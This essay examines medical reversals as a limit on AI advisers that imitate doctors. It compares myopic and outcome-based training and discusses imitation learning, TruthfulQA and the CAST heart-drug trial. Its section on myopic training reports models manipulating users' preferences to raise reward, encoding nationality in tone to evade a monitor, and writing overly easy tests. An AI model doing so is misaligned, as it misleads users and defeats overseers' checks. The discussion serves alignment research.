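# Medical reversals and other entrenched expert errors as a limit on AI that imitates practitioners

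## Imitating experts or optimizing results, and what a medical reversal is

A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that an established medical practice is no better, or is worse, than the practice it replaced or than doing less. The doctors who prescribed the drug or performed the operation usually did so in good faith and with their colleagues' support. Reversals bear on a choice in AI safety, which is whether to train an AI adviser to do what good doctors, teachers and therapists do or to train it on how the people it advises fare. An adviser that copies practitioners copies their profession's errors too. Training on results could expose those errors, but it also carries a danger of its own.

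### Why reward for lasting benefit can go wrong

Suppose an AI system advises the same people for years, such as a patient with diabetes or a pupil learning to read, and its developers want it to do them lasting good. The obvious method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that came before a high reward. The developers therefore base the adviser's reward on how each person is doing one or five years later.

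Optimizing results requires a number that measures them. A laboratory can measure blood sugar, but much of what people want from a teacher or a therapist has no laboratory test, so the number comes from the person, as a rating, a questionnaire about mood, or a decision to keep subscribing. An AI adviser can raise that number by improving the person's life, but also by lowering what the person hopes for or persuading them that things are going well when they aren't. The reward is the same in each case, so training strengthens whichever method works, and an adviser with years of conversations ahead of it has many chances to discover what works.

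In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. If training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her, leaving her eating badly but truly content. Their formal model allows the AI's actions to change the rule by which a person scores events. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He scores the first one the AI shows him at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. From the third step on, converting Bob gives a higher total score than leaving him alone. They also prove that, for people with two possible scoring rules, if the AI can earn a higher average score from the changed person than from the unchanged one by some fixed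 margin, the best policy over a long enough horizon always includes the change.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that a long series of exchanges can shift a user's preferences toward ones the system satisfies more easily, while each reply looks helpful on its own. The user may not notice this shift.

Myopic training, which rewards each action on its own and never for its later effects, takes this reward away. In ordinary reinforcement learning the program looks for the action *a* in situation *s* that maximizes

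r(s, a) + γ · (reward at the next step) + γ² · (reward at the step after) + …

where *r* is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training sets γ to zero, so that only r(s, a) is left. If a move earns nothing today and a great deal next year, training gives it no credit for next year, and it never strengthens the opening move of a long manipulation for the sake of what follows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, put this as a theorem about "control incentives". A program has such an incentive over some quantity if it could score higher by controlling it. Ordinary training creates control incentives over every later state and reward, and the paper's myopic method creates them only over the present ones.

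A program that learns only from immediate results also misses lasting benefits. It gives no credit to an exercise that frustrates a pupil today but makes her a reader in two years. Carroll and colleagues note that changing people for the better may be the main point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot, but such a program has no incentive to attempt it. The program can also do harm. Their example is clickbait, which attracts users at once but loses their trust later, so a longer horizon would have discouraged it.

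Critics of today's chatbots describe the same property as a defect. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object that current training relies on what users prefer in the moment and misses slow effects such as the loss of skills. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users even gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, want companies to offer a mode that rewards delayed results such as less regret and steady progress toward a person's goals. They concede that such signals are sparse and noisy, and that training tends to drift toward whatever dense signal is available. Regret and progress are also largely self-reported, so this proposal faces the problem of Alice again.

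### The dispute over myopic training

If the program is not allowed to learn foresight from results, someone else has to supply it. One design, *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), uses approval, a judgment that an action was good, which may come from the client, a practitioner or an overseer. The overseer estimates how useful an action will prove, and the program receives that estimate as its immediate reward.

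The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training gives little protection. The supervisor has to score each action without seeing its results, so it must forecast where the action leads. This is far harder than recognizing a good result, and the forecasts have to be good to train a capable program. Ngo's example is a program that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favor of AI. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor forecasts how the book will continue, is slightly persuaded by the propaganda in that forecast, and raises the score. Training then rewards the manipulation, even though each score covers only one step. A supervisor with vaguer forecasts would avoid the propaganda, but Ngo doubts that it could supervise anything difficult, such as building a rocket, where the choice of a bolt matters months later.

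He added a point of mathematics. Take any rule M(s, a) that scores single actions. There is always an ordinary reward for which M is the best attainable long-run value, namely

R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The same planning therefore scores well under both kinds of training.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that a program trained myopically may still think far ahead, but argued that errors in approval do less damage than errors in reward. A well-known boat-racing program had learned to drive in circles collecting points, which a person approving each maneuver would never have allowed. Ngo replied that a supervisor watching that closely could just as well notice the fault and correct the reward.

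The experiments in *MONA* give some support to both. In one, a language model rewrote made-up loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, with a monitor penalizing any mention of it, and then decided on each application from the rewritten text alone. The applications were designed so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more grudgingly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With myopic training it did not, and it scored about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality. In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Myopic training produced better programs,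 although the measured scores were lower.

When the researchers instead let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval for the first step, the smuggling returned. This is close to a case Ngo had raised, in which the supervisor runs the plan in a simulation to see how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether the plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences. They rank several ways of producing approval, from an overseer who predicts how the plan would go if the overseer carried it out to one who tries it in the real world. They expect measured reward to rise and safety to fall as approval depends more on actual outcomes.

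This condition is severe for a program that advises patients. If the overseer is a cardiologist who believes in a useless drug, the plan to prescribe it seems good, and the program earns approval for it every time. *MONA* proves that its method can do at least as well as copying an expert, but the proof assumes that approval correctly measures the value of each action, and a mistaken cardiologist's approval does not. The paper acknowledges a loss in performance and does not recommend the method for current systems. The method also does not prevent flattery, since a flattering reply is a single step.

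The other design is imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce what demonstrators do or say without measuring the results. Evan Hubinger, another researcher in the 2020 exchange, pointed out that Ngo's argument does not apply to such a model. It is scored on how closely its actions match what the demonstrator would have done. Nobody judges those actions by their predicted or actual consequences, so the model gains nothing by manipulating a judge. Ngo called this reasonable and doubted only that imitation could keep up with other methods.

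That doubt matters less for advice to patients and pupils than for superhuman engineering, because an AI as good as a good family doctor would be very valuable. The experts being imitated also think ahead. A good doctor considers the patient's next ten years, and a good teacher sets a frustrating exercise because it will help the pupil later. Anderson and colleagues take mentors, coaches and therapists as their model, since people trust such advisers because they will say something unwelcome now for a later benefit. A program that copies these experts can give farsighted advice without ever having been rewarded for outcomes in the far future.

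The objection to imitation is that it reproduces shared errors, which are mistakes that most practitioners make in the same direction. If one doctor in ten overprescribes a sedative, a model that imitates the typical doctor won't pick up the habit, and where doctors err in different ways, the model can even outperform the doctors it learned from. But if nearly all doctors believe in a worthless operation, the model will recommend it too. Training on more doctors, or more careful ones, doesn't help if they share the belief. Hubinger's defense relies on the imitator never being trained on consequences, which also means that consequences can't correct its errors.

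### What it takes to know a result

How much this matters depends on what kind of feedback could have shown practitioners their error. Outcome feedback is information on how people fared after an action. It is uncontrolled when it covers only people who received the treatment, and controlled when it compares them with similar people who received different treatment. A doctor who treats a hundred patients for back pain and sees eighty recover has uncontrolled feedback, and cannot tell from it how many would have recovered anyway.

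It is hard to know whether treated and untreated patients are similar. Suppose surgeons offer an operation mainly to patients fit enough to survive it. Those patients will outlive the rest even if the operation does nothing. This is confounding, in which observers mistake the effect of some other difference between treated and untreated people for an effect of treatment. Analysts can adjust for the differences they have measured, but not directly for those they haven't. A randomized trial deals with both by assigning people to treatments by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck and treatment. The differences due to luck shrink as the trial grows, but small trials can still mislead. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, describe the case of olaratumab, a drug for sarcoma. American regulators approved it in 2016 based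 on a small randomized study, and thousands of patients received it. In 2019 a larger trial found no gain in survival.

A study can also measure the wrong thing. A surrogate outcome is a measurement, such as a heart tracing or the size of a tumor, that stands in for the result that matters to the patient. Researchers use surrogates because they can measure them sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for metastatic breast cancer in 2008 through its accelerated program, which accepts surrogates. Later research found that the drug did not lengthen life, and the agency withdrew the approval in November 2011. A year of treatment cost $88,000 per patient by then, according to *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019).

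So a profession can track results closely and still share an error, if the feedback is uncontrolled, confounded or based on a surrogate outcome. There is a little direct evidence on why discarded practices were first adopted. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 109 publications about dropping established practices. Only 16 gave the original reason for adopting the practice, and ten of those named observational research, meaning studies that follow patients without assigning their treatment.

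### Reversal and replacement

Niven and colleagues use heart attack treatment to distinguish two reasons medicine drops a practice. In a replacement, a better treatment supplants the old one, as when the clot-dissolving drug tenecteplase supplants the older alteplase. In a reversal, the practice turns out to be ineffective or harmful, as happened with certain drugs that doctors gave to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack.

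An AI that learned from doctors who used the older clot-dissolving drug is out of date, but its patients still benefit from the second-best treatment, and newer demonstrations would fix the problem. If it learned a practice that is due for reversal, its patients get no benefit or are harmed from the first day, and even the newest demonstrations contain the same mistake until somebody runs the trial.

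A reversal is a finding about a trial's patients as a group, and some of them may have benefited. Haslam and colleagues mention erlotinib and gefitinib, two lung-cancer drugs that several trials found did not prolong survival. Further work showed that patients whose tumors carried particular genetic changes did respond, so the error was giving the drugs to patients without those changes.

### How often trials reverse a practice

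Most of the figures in circulation come from three surveys of medical journals by overlapping teams. *A decade of reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, covered ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 1,344 articles on a medical practice, 363 (27%) tested an established one. Of those, 146 (40%) found it no better than a lesser treatment, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive. Herrera-Perez and colleagues extended the search to three general journals but included only randomized trials, and found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials (13%). Haslam's team did the same for three cancer journals and found 64 among 1,542 trials (4%).

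The headline percentages, 40, 13 and 4, look wildly inconsistent, mostly because they have different denominators. The first counts only tests of established practices, and the other two count trials of new treatments as well. Using the papers' own counts, one can put them side by side:

| Survey | Studies of a practice | Tests of an established practice | Reversals | Share of all studies | Share of tests of established practices |
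|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 4% | 13% |

The percentages in the last column still range from 13% to 40%. Some of that variation may be due to differences in method, since the 2013 survey included studies of every design, and some may be due to real differences between fields and journals.

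None of these figures is the share of medical practice that is wrong, though people have read them that way. Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013), a news item on the first survey, opened with the claim that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. The survey's 40% was a share of 363 tests. Researchers tend to test practices that informed people already doubt, because trials are expensive and an ethics committee will hardly let anyone withhold a treatment that plainly works. Nobody randomizes patients with type 1 diabetes to go without insulin, for example. Leading journals may add to this bias, since editors choose what to print and the reversal of a standard treatment makes a striking article.

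The counts of reversals are also less reliable than they look. In the two later surveys, a practice counted as established if a guideline recommended it or there was proof that someone used it outside a trial. Reviewers of the 2019 paper asked whether that was too permissive, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues granted that use may have ranged from "some use to near total use". A practice that only a few enthusiasts follow is not a shared error, and an AI that imitates typical doctors would seldom pick it up. A trial could also count as a reversal because it failed to show a statistically significant benefit, which is weaker evidence than showing that there is no benefit.

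To check the reversals against other trials, both later teams looked for systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, and removed any reversal that a review contradicted. Of the 396 reversals remaining in the general journals, reviews confirmed 209 (53%) and were inconclusive on 109, while 78 had no review. In the cancer journals, reviews confirmed only 20 of the remaining 64, and 41 had no review. Reviews that reached a clear conclusion usually agreed with the trial, by 209 to 19 in the general journals and 20 to 4 in the cancer journals. Some of the unreviewed reversals would presumably be contradicted too, though probably a minority.

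There are also reasons to think the true number is higher. Most practices are never tested in a good trial. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, distinguish practices that evidence has contradicted from unproven ones, and the surveys can count only the contradicted ones. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found few reversals in that specialty, and suggests that one reason is that most of its recommendations rest on weak evidence, such as expert opinion, which researchers may rarely test rigorously. A low count can therefore mean either that a field's practices are sound or that nobody has tested them. Testing also usually needs funding from someone with no product to sell. Industry alone funded 9% of the reversals in the general journals, and non-industry sources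 alone funded 64%.

For an AI that imitates doctors, the delay before a practice is reversed may matter more than any of these percentages. Haslam and colleagues searched the literature for the earliest sign that doctors were using each of their 64 cancer practices. The median gap between that first sign and the trial that reversed the practice was at least nine years, and the longest was at least fifty. A model trained on oncologists' decisions during those years could have learned the practice, and copying them more faithfully would have made the model more likely to recommend it.

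## When a model trained on experts copies their mistakes and when it does better

A model trained only to imitate chess players can play better than any of them, but the same kind of training preserves the errors doctors share, which medical reversals later correct.

### What the two kinds of training measure

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, writes both kinds of training in one notation, with statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, as his example. Let X stand for what the clinician knows about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, and T for the treatment. A policy π gives the probability of each treatment for each kind of patient. The utility U measures how good the result is for the patient, counting heart attacks and strokes but also side effects. The treatment problem is then to find

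π* = the policy π that maximizes E[U(T, X)]

where E is the average over patients treated according to π. Calculating that average requires P(u | do(t), x), the probability of each result if somebody gives treatment t to a patient with characteristics x. The "do" marks an intervention. Without it, the expression would describe patients who happened to receive the treatment, and confounding could distort it. An ideal randomized trial estimates the version with the "do".

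Imitation solves a different problem:

π̂ = the policy π that minimizes KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy the clinicians actually follow, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with zero meaning they match. The expression does not include the utility U.

Suppose cardiologists in two worlds prescribe a drug to 90% of patients with some condition and choose those patients in the same way. For every hundred patients treated, the drug saves five lives in one world and kills five patients in the other. The prescribing records are identical, so any given policy gets the same imitation score in both worlds, and the best-scoring policy prescribes to 90% of patients in both. In the world where the drug kills, a model that never prescribed it would save the most lives but get the worst possible score, because its choices would be as far as possible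 from the clinicians' choices.

Real records contain more than the decision. If the training notes include follow-up visits, the notes from the two worlds will differ, since one set reports more deaths. An imitator would learn to write follow-up notes that report more deaths, but it would prescribe as before. Its training rewards it for predicting each part of the record, and never for choosing treatments that lead to better notes later. Somebody has to add the information that survival is good. Weisenthal suggests extracting it from notes written up to ten years after the prescription, and then maximizing

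E[U(T, X)] − λ · d(π, π̂)

where d is the distance from the clinicians' practice and λ sets how much that distance counts. A very large λ gives imitation again, and λ = 0 gives pure optimization of results. Any λ small enough to let the model depart from practice also lets in the problem of confounded records.

A model trained to imitate clinicians can still learn from results indirectly. Weisenthal notes that when clinicians base their choices on evidence, a model that copies them also picks up some of that evidence. The model is then about as responsive to results as the profession is.

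Today's chatbots still have this problem, even though they do more than imitate. Developers first train them to imitate text and then to produce answers that users prefer, so the second stage optimizes for the user's satisfaction with the answer rather than the patient's utility. Weisenthal points out that if the people rating a chatbot's answers favored diet and exercise, it would probably recommend those over statins, though the chance that either works doesn't depend on who is asking. He also warns that a model trained on medical notes would use the vocabulary so well that it could appear to practice evidence-based medicine without weighing any risks or benefits.

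### How a copy can beat its teachers

A perfect copy of a group of experts can't outscore the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for a model that learns from *k* experts who all face the same questions. The copy draws its answers from the average of their distributions,

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y | x)

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert *i* gives answer y to question x. Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, and an average is never higher than its largest member.

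To do better, the model has to give answers in different proportions from those it learned. One way is to lower its temperature, a setting that controls how often it gives less likely answers. At temperature 1 it gives each answer as often as it learned to, and near 0 it almost always gives the most likely one. If most experts find the right move in a position and the others make various mistakes, the right move is the most likely answer, so sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote among the experts.

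Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess games from ten months of the Lichess website's archive, which held about a billion games for that period. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to continue the written record of a game, and the researchers never gave them the rules or the players' ratings. The records ended with the result, but the training did not favor the winner's moves. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set at three strengths. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

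The improvement came from a few positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players make different blunders. Lowering the temperature of the 1000-capped model raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

The failure of the strongest model is more relevant to medicine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They found that moves in common positions varied less in the 1500-capped games, which fits that explanation without proving it. If they are right, 1500-rated players fall short of 2000 largely because of shared weaknesses, which a vote among them can't correct. The researchers claim only that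 their method removes errors, and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

### When most experts share the mistake

When clinicians err independently, their majority vote can be far more accurate than any one of them. If 101 clinicians choose between two treatments, and each independently picks the better one 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong in roughly one case out of 75,000. A model trained on their choices could gain the same advantage by picking the treatment they choose most often.

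Now suppose that 85% of clinicians share a harmful habit, such as prescribing a drug that shortens life. A model that copies them at temperature 1 prescribes it 85% of the time. Language models usually apply a temperature *t* by raising each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are squared, which gives

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97

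and a model that always takes the likeliest answer prescribes the drug every time.

| Temperature | Model picks the better treatment, if 70% of clinicians do | Model picks the harmful drug, if 85% of clinicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 97% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 100% |

The imitator in the last row is worse than the profession it learned from, because it always prescribes the drug, while 15% of clinicians don't.

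*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples from one model grows, the vote among them settles on whichever answer the model is most likely to give, right or wrong. The right answer can therefore win with only 30% of the votes, provided the other 70% is spread thinly over many different mistakes.

The mathematics behind such votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, whose jury theorem of 1785 says that a majority of independent voters, each right more than half the time, approaches certainty as their number grows. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for what happens when the voters are not independent. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, N voters are worth only

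N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts by a model are worth 2.6. By the same formula 101 clinicians would be worth about 3.3, and a million would be worth hardly any more, because the value can never exceed 1/ρ.

Consulting several AI systems may not protect a patient from this, because their errors are correlated too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a study of models that check mathematical solutions step by step, voting lowered one model's score on a set of altered problems from 76% to 32%. The paper's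 explanation is that voting reinforces a wrong rule that the model applies consistently.

A model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons before answering, but when it is wrong, asking it again is less likely to reveal the mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agreed. Reasoning raised the rate of agreement in all ten comparisons. On a set of hard science questions, for instance, it rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which a model was right in fewer than half of its attempts fell from 37% to 14%.

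### Choosing between specialists and combining them

Voting is only one way for a model to surpass the experts it imitates. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three: denoising, selection and generalization. The researchers tested each using simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about a fictional world, so the model could not have seen the facts anywhere else.

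Denoising, the same effect as in the chess result, requires the experts' errors to be independent. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and independently made up the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. The experts were usually wrong, but no single wrong answer was as common as the right one.

Selection means following whichever expert knows the subject. It can work even where non-experts share a misconception, as long as experts write more about what they know than about what they don't. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

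E[(r(a) − r(b)) · (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

where r is the quality of an expert's answer to a question, g is the share of the writing on that question that comes from that expert, and E averages over questions. In the simulation, experts who each knew as little as 1% of the facts could together train a nearly perfect model, if there were enough of them and they kept to their own subjects.

This is true of much of medicine. Cardiologists write more about heart failure than dermatologists do and know more about it, so a model trained on both will mostly repeat what the cardiologists wrote. In a medical reversal, the opposite can be true. The surgeons who perform an operation usually write most of the literature on it. If the operation is useless, r on that question is lowest for the people whose g is highest, and the product is negative. The model may still do better than every surgeon on average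 across all questions while repeating their mistake on this one.

In generalization, the model combines facts that no single expert holds. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, and answering where the book's author was born requires both facts. This proved much harder, and the model answered only 34% of such questions correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. It answered over 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step. A medical model might similarly combine a pharmacologist's knowledge of a drug with a cardiologist's knowledge of the heart and produce a reason to doubt a common prescription. That would be useful, but it would be a hypothesis, and results in patients might not support it.

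Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not capture what they call skill discovery. Many reversals are discoveries of this kind. Before the trial, some doctors may have suspected that the treatment did nothing, but none had the comparison that would show it. A model therefore had no doctor to select and no set of known facts that settled the question.

### What counts as a sign of skill

If a few clinicians do avoid the harmful drug, a model could in principle learn from them and ignore the rest. Several methods try to work out from the demonstrations alone who is skilled. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that each demonstrator follows the best policy part of the time and otherwise acts at random:

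πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ) / (number of possible actions)

In this formula, ρᵢ is the skill of demonstrator *i*, from 0 to 1, not a correlation. Training adjusts π* and all the skill levels together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The method uses no reward data, so it estimates skill from how well a demonstrator's actions agree with π*, which is learned from the same group of people.

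This method can work well. Given chess endgames by five groups of players, it correctly ranked the groups by strength without seeing their ratings. In a simple simulated maze with obstacles, it learned from ten demonstrators, nine of whom acted almost entirely at random, and scored 0.91 out of 1, while plain imitation scored 0.18. One competent demonstrator was enough because the other nine followed no shared pattern.

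Clinicians who share a habit agree with each other. Suppose 85 clinicians always prescribe a harmful drug, 15 never do, and the record contains one decision by each. If the method takes prescribing as the best policy, it gives the 85 a skill of 1 and treats the 15 as guessing at random, so the record has a probability of (1/2)¹⁵. If it takes not prescribing as best, it treats the 85 as guessing, and the probability drops to (1/2)⁸⁵. Training picks the first explanation because it makes the record more probable, so the 15 who are right get a skill of zero. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that their model of error is simple and leave non-random errors to future work.

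*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution to this problem. Its method assumes that demonstrators mix good and bad behavior in different proportions, and it uses those differences to sort actions into two kinds without assuming that the more common kind is better. In one test, six demonstrators controlled simulated robots and acted well only 5% to 15% of the time. With a four-legged robot, the method scored about 5,900 points and plain imitation scored about 1,500. This suggests that a model can learn from a minority of good actions even when the errors in the majority are systematic.

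But the method can mistake the bad behavior for the good, because the demonstrations don't show which is which. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check five of the sorted actions, though they found that checking one worked about as well. A reliable answer was available in their simulations because they had produced the good behavior by training on the true reward. In a hospital the expert would be a clinician, and if that clinician believed in the drug, the method would learn the habit more thoroughly than before. The method needs only a single yes or no, but it has to come from somebody who knows how the patients fared.

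The method also needs demonstrators who differ from one another. When all six had similar skill, many of the actions it first labeled good were bad (more than half on one robot), though further training corrected most of these mistakes. If every clinician follows a habit to the same degree, the method has no differences to use.

### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the idea that a language model may give a false answer because it imitates its training text well. When GPT-3 got a multiplication wrong, it had failed to learn the pattern in that text, and a better model would get it right. But it wrote that coughing can help stop a heart attack because people often write that. The paper calls this second kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the training text makes likely, and predicts that better imitators will make more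 of these errors.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model, a version of GPT-3 instructed to be helpful, was truthful on 58% of them, and a person with internet access on 94%. Larger models generally did worse. The largest in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said something true but useless about glass, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. To check whether the odd style of the questions caused this pattern, Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each to make it ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those. The 58% doesn't show how often GPT-3 was truthful in general, because for about half of the test they had discarded the questions it consistently got right.

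Developers stopped relying on imitation alone, so the trend with size did not determine how later models performed. Lin and colleagues recommended training toward other objectives, and an update to their paper reported that newer models, including some trained on human feedback or allowed to search the web, did better but still fell well short of the human score. *What Is TruthfulQA?*, a page by FutureAGI, which sells evaluation tools, reports that leading models scored above 85% on a multiple-choice version by May 2026. Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC* still lists another multiple-choice version as unsaturated, but its data come from 150 models on an earlier public leaderboard.

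This progress concerns errors that somebody had already corrected. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it met roughly the standard of a scientific article or Wikipedia, and a careful person can refute nearly every false belief in the test in two minutes online. Developers can train such a belief out of a model by showing it the right answer, without following up any patients. When a medical practice is mistaken but no trial has yet reversed it, the reference works contain the error too, so a test built on the same standard would mark a model that recommended the practice as truthful.

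## Heart-rhythm drugs after a heart attack, a practice based on mechanism

In the 1980s many cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, because physiology suggested that this would prevent sudden death. A randomized trial then showed that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Doctors already knew much about how such drugs could do harm, so the case is a test of whether better reasoning about the body could have corrected the error without information on how patients fared.

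### Why suppressing the extra beats made sense

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle and leaves a scar. In many survivors, the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, then produce extra beats, which the patient may not feel. Follow-up studies found that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, even among patients whose hearts pumped equally well. Sudden deaths usually came from dangerous rhythms such as ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping. Doctors saw the extra beats as a warning sign and a probable trigger.

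Drugs could suppress the extra beats. Hampton (2015), in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias*, recalls from his career as a cardiologist that once lidocaine was found to do this in the 1970s, it seemed obvious that such drugs would reduce early deaths. That conclusion also assumes that the extra beats cause the deaths, rather than merely accompanying a badly damaged heart, and that the drugs have no other important effects.

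Two newer drugs, flecainide and encainide, went on sale in the United States in 1986 and 1987. The Food and Drug Administration approved them for life-threatening arrhythmias (disturbances of heart rhythm) and for milder ones that caused symptoms, if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Maloney (1989) writes in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that doctors also used them widely for benign extra beats, and that advertisements in medical journals played down the drugs' ability to worsen heart rhythm. According to the manufacturers, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two by April 1989.

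### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study in 1982 to find drugs that suppressed extra beats safely, and in 1987 it started a trial large enough to measure their effect on deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the trial, gives the conditions for entry. Patients had to have at least six extra beats an hour on a portable heart monitor worn for 18 hours or more, and a ventricle that expelled no more than 55% of its blood with each beat, or no more than 40% if the heart attack was over 90 days old. The investigators excluded people whose arrhythmias caused severe symptoms.

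Every patient first took a drug openly while doctors checked whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, and whose short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%, entered the randomized part. They then received encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. Of the 2,309 people recruited by the end of March 1989, 1,727 entered this part. The design made the trial a favorable test of the theory, because nobody could blame a bad result on the drugs failing to suppress the beats.

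In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the deaths, and the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide that month. The *Preliminary report* (1989) covered an average of ten months of treatment. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* summarizes the complete 1991 count, which included a few more patients.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **1989 report:** patients | 730 | 725 |
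| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| **1991 report:** patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |

The 1991 figures amount to one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. The investigators kept testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that too. In its first two weeks of use, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who took a placebo or nothing.

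A cardiologist would have had trouble noticing this harm in the clinic. The surviving patients on encainide or flecainide were no more likely than the placebo group to have fainted, developed heart failure or had another heart attack. Counting deaths might not have helped much either. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that arrhythmia killed unusually few of the placebo patients, about as few as in earlier trials of heart attack survivors who had no ventricular arrhythmia. A doctor who compared the death rate of treated patients with the rate expected for people with frequent extra beats would therefore have underestimated the harm or missed it. The placebo rate may have been low because patients whose extra beats respond to a drug are healthier to begin with. If so, doctors would have seen patients whose beats were well suppressed outlive the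 others and credited the drug.

### How a drug can improve a surrogate outcome and still kill

The count of extra beats was a surrogate outcome. A drug's effect on deaths has two parts:

change in deaths = change due to fewer extra beats + change due to everything else the drug does

A heart monitor gives some information about the first part and almost none about the second. Even the first part may be zero if the extra beats are only a sign of scarring.

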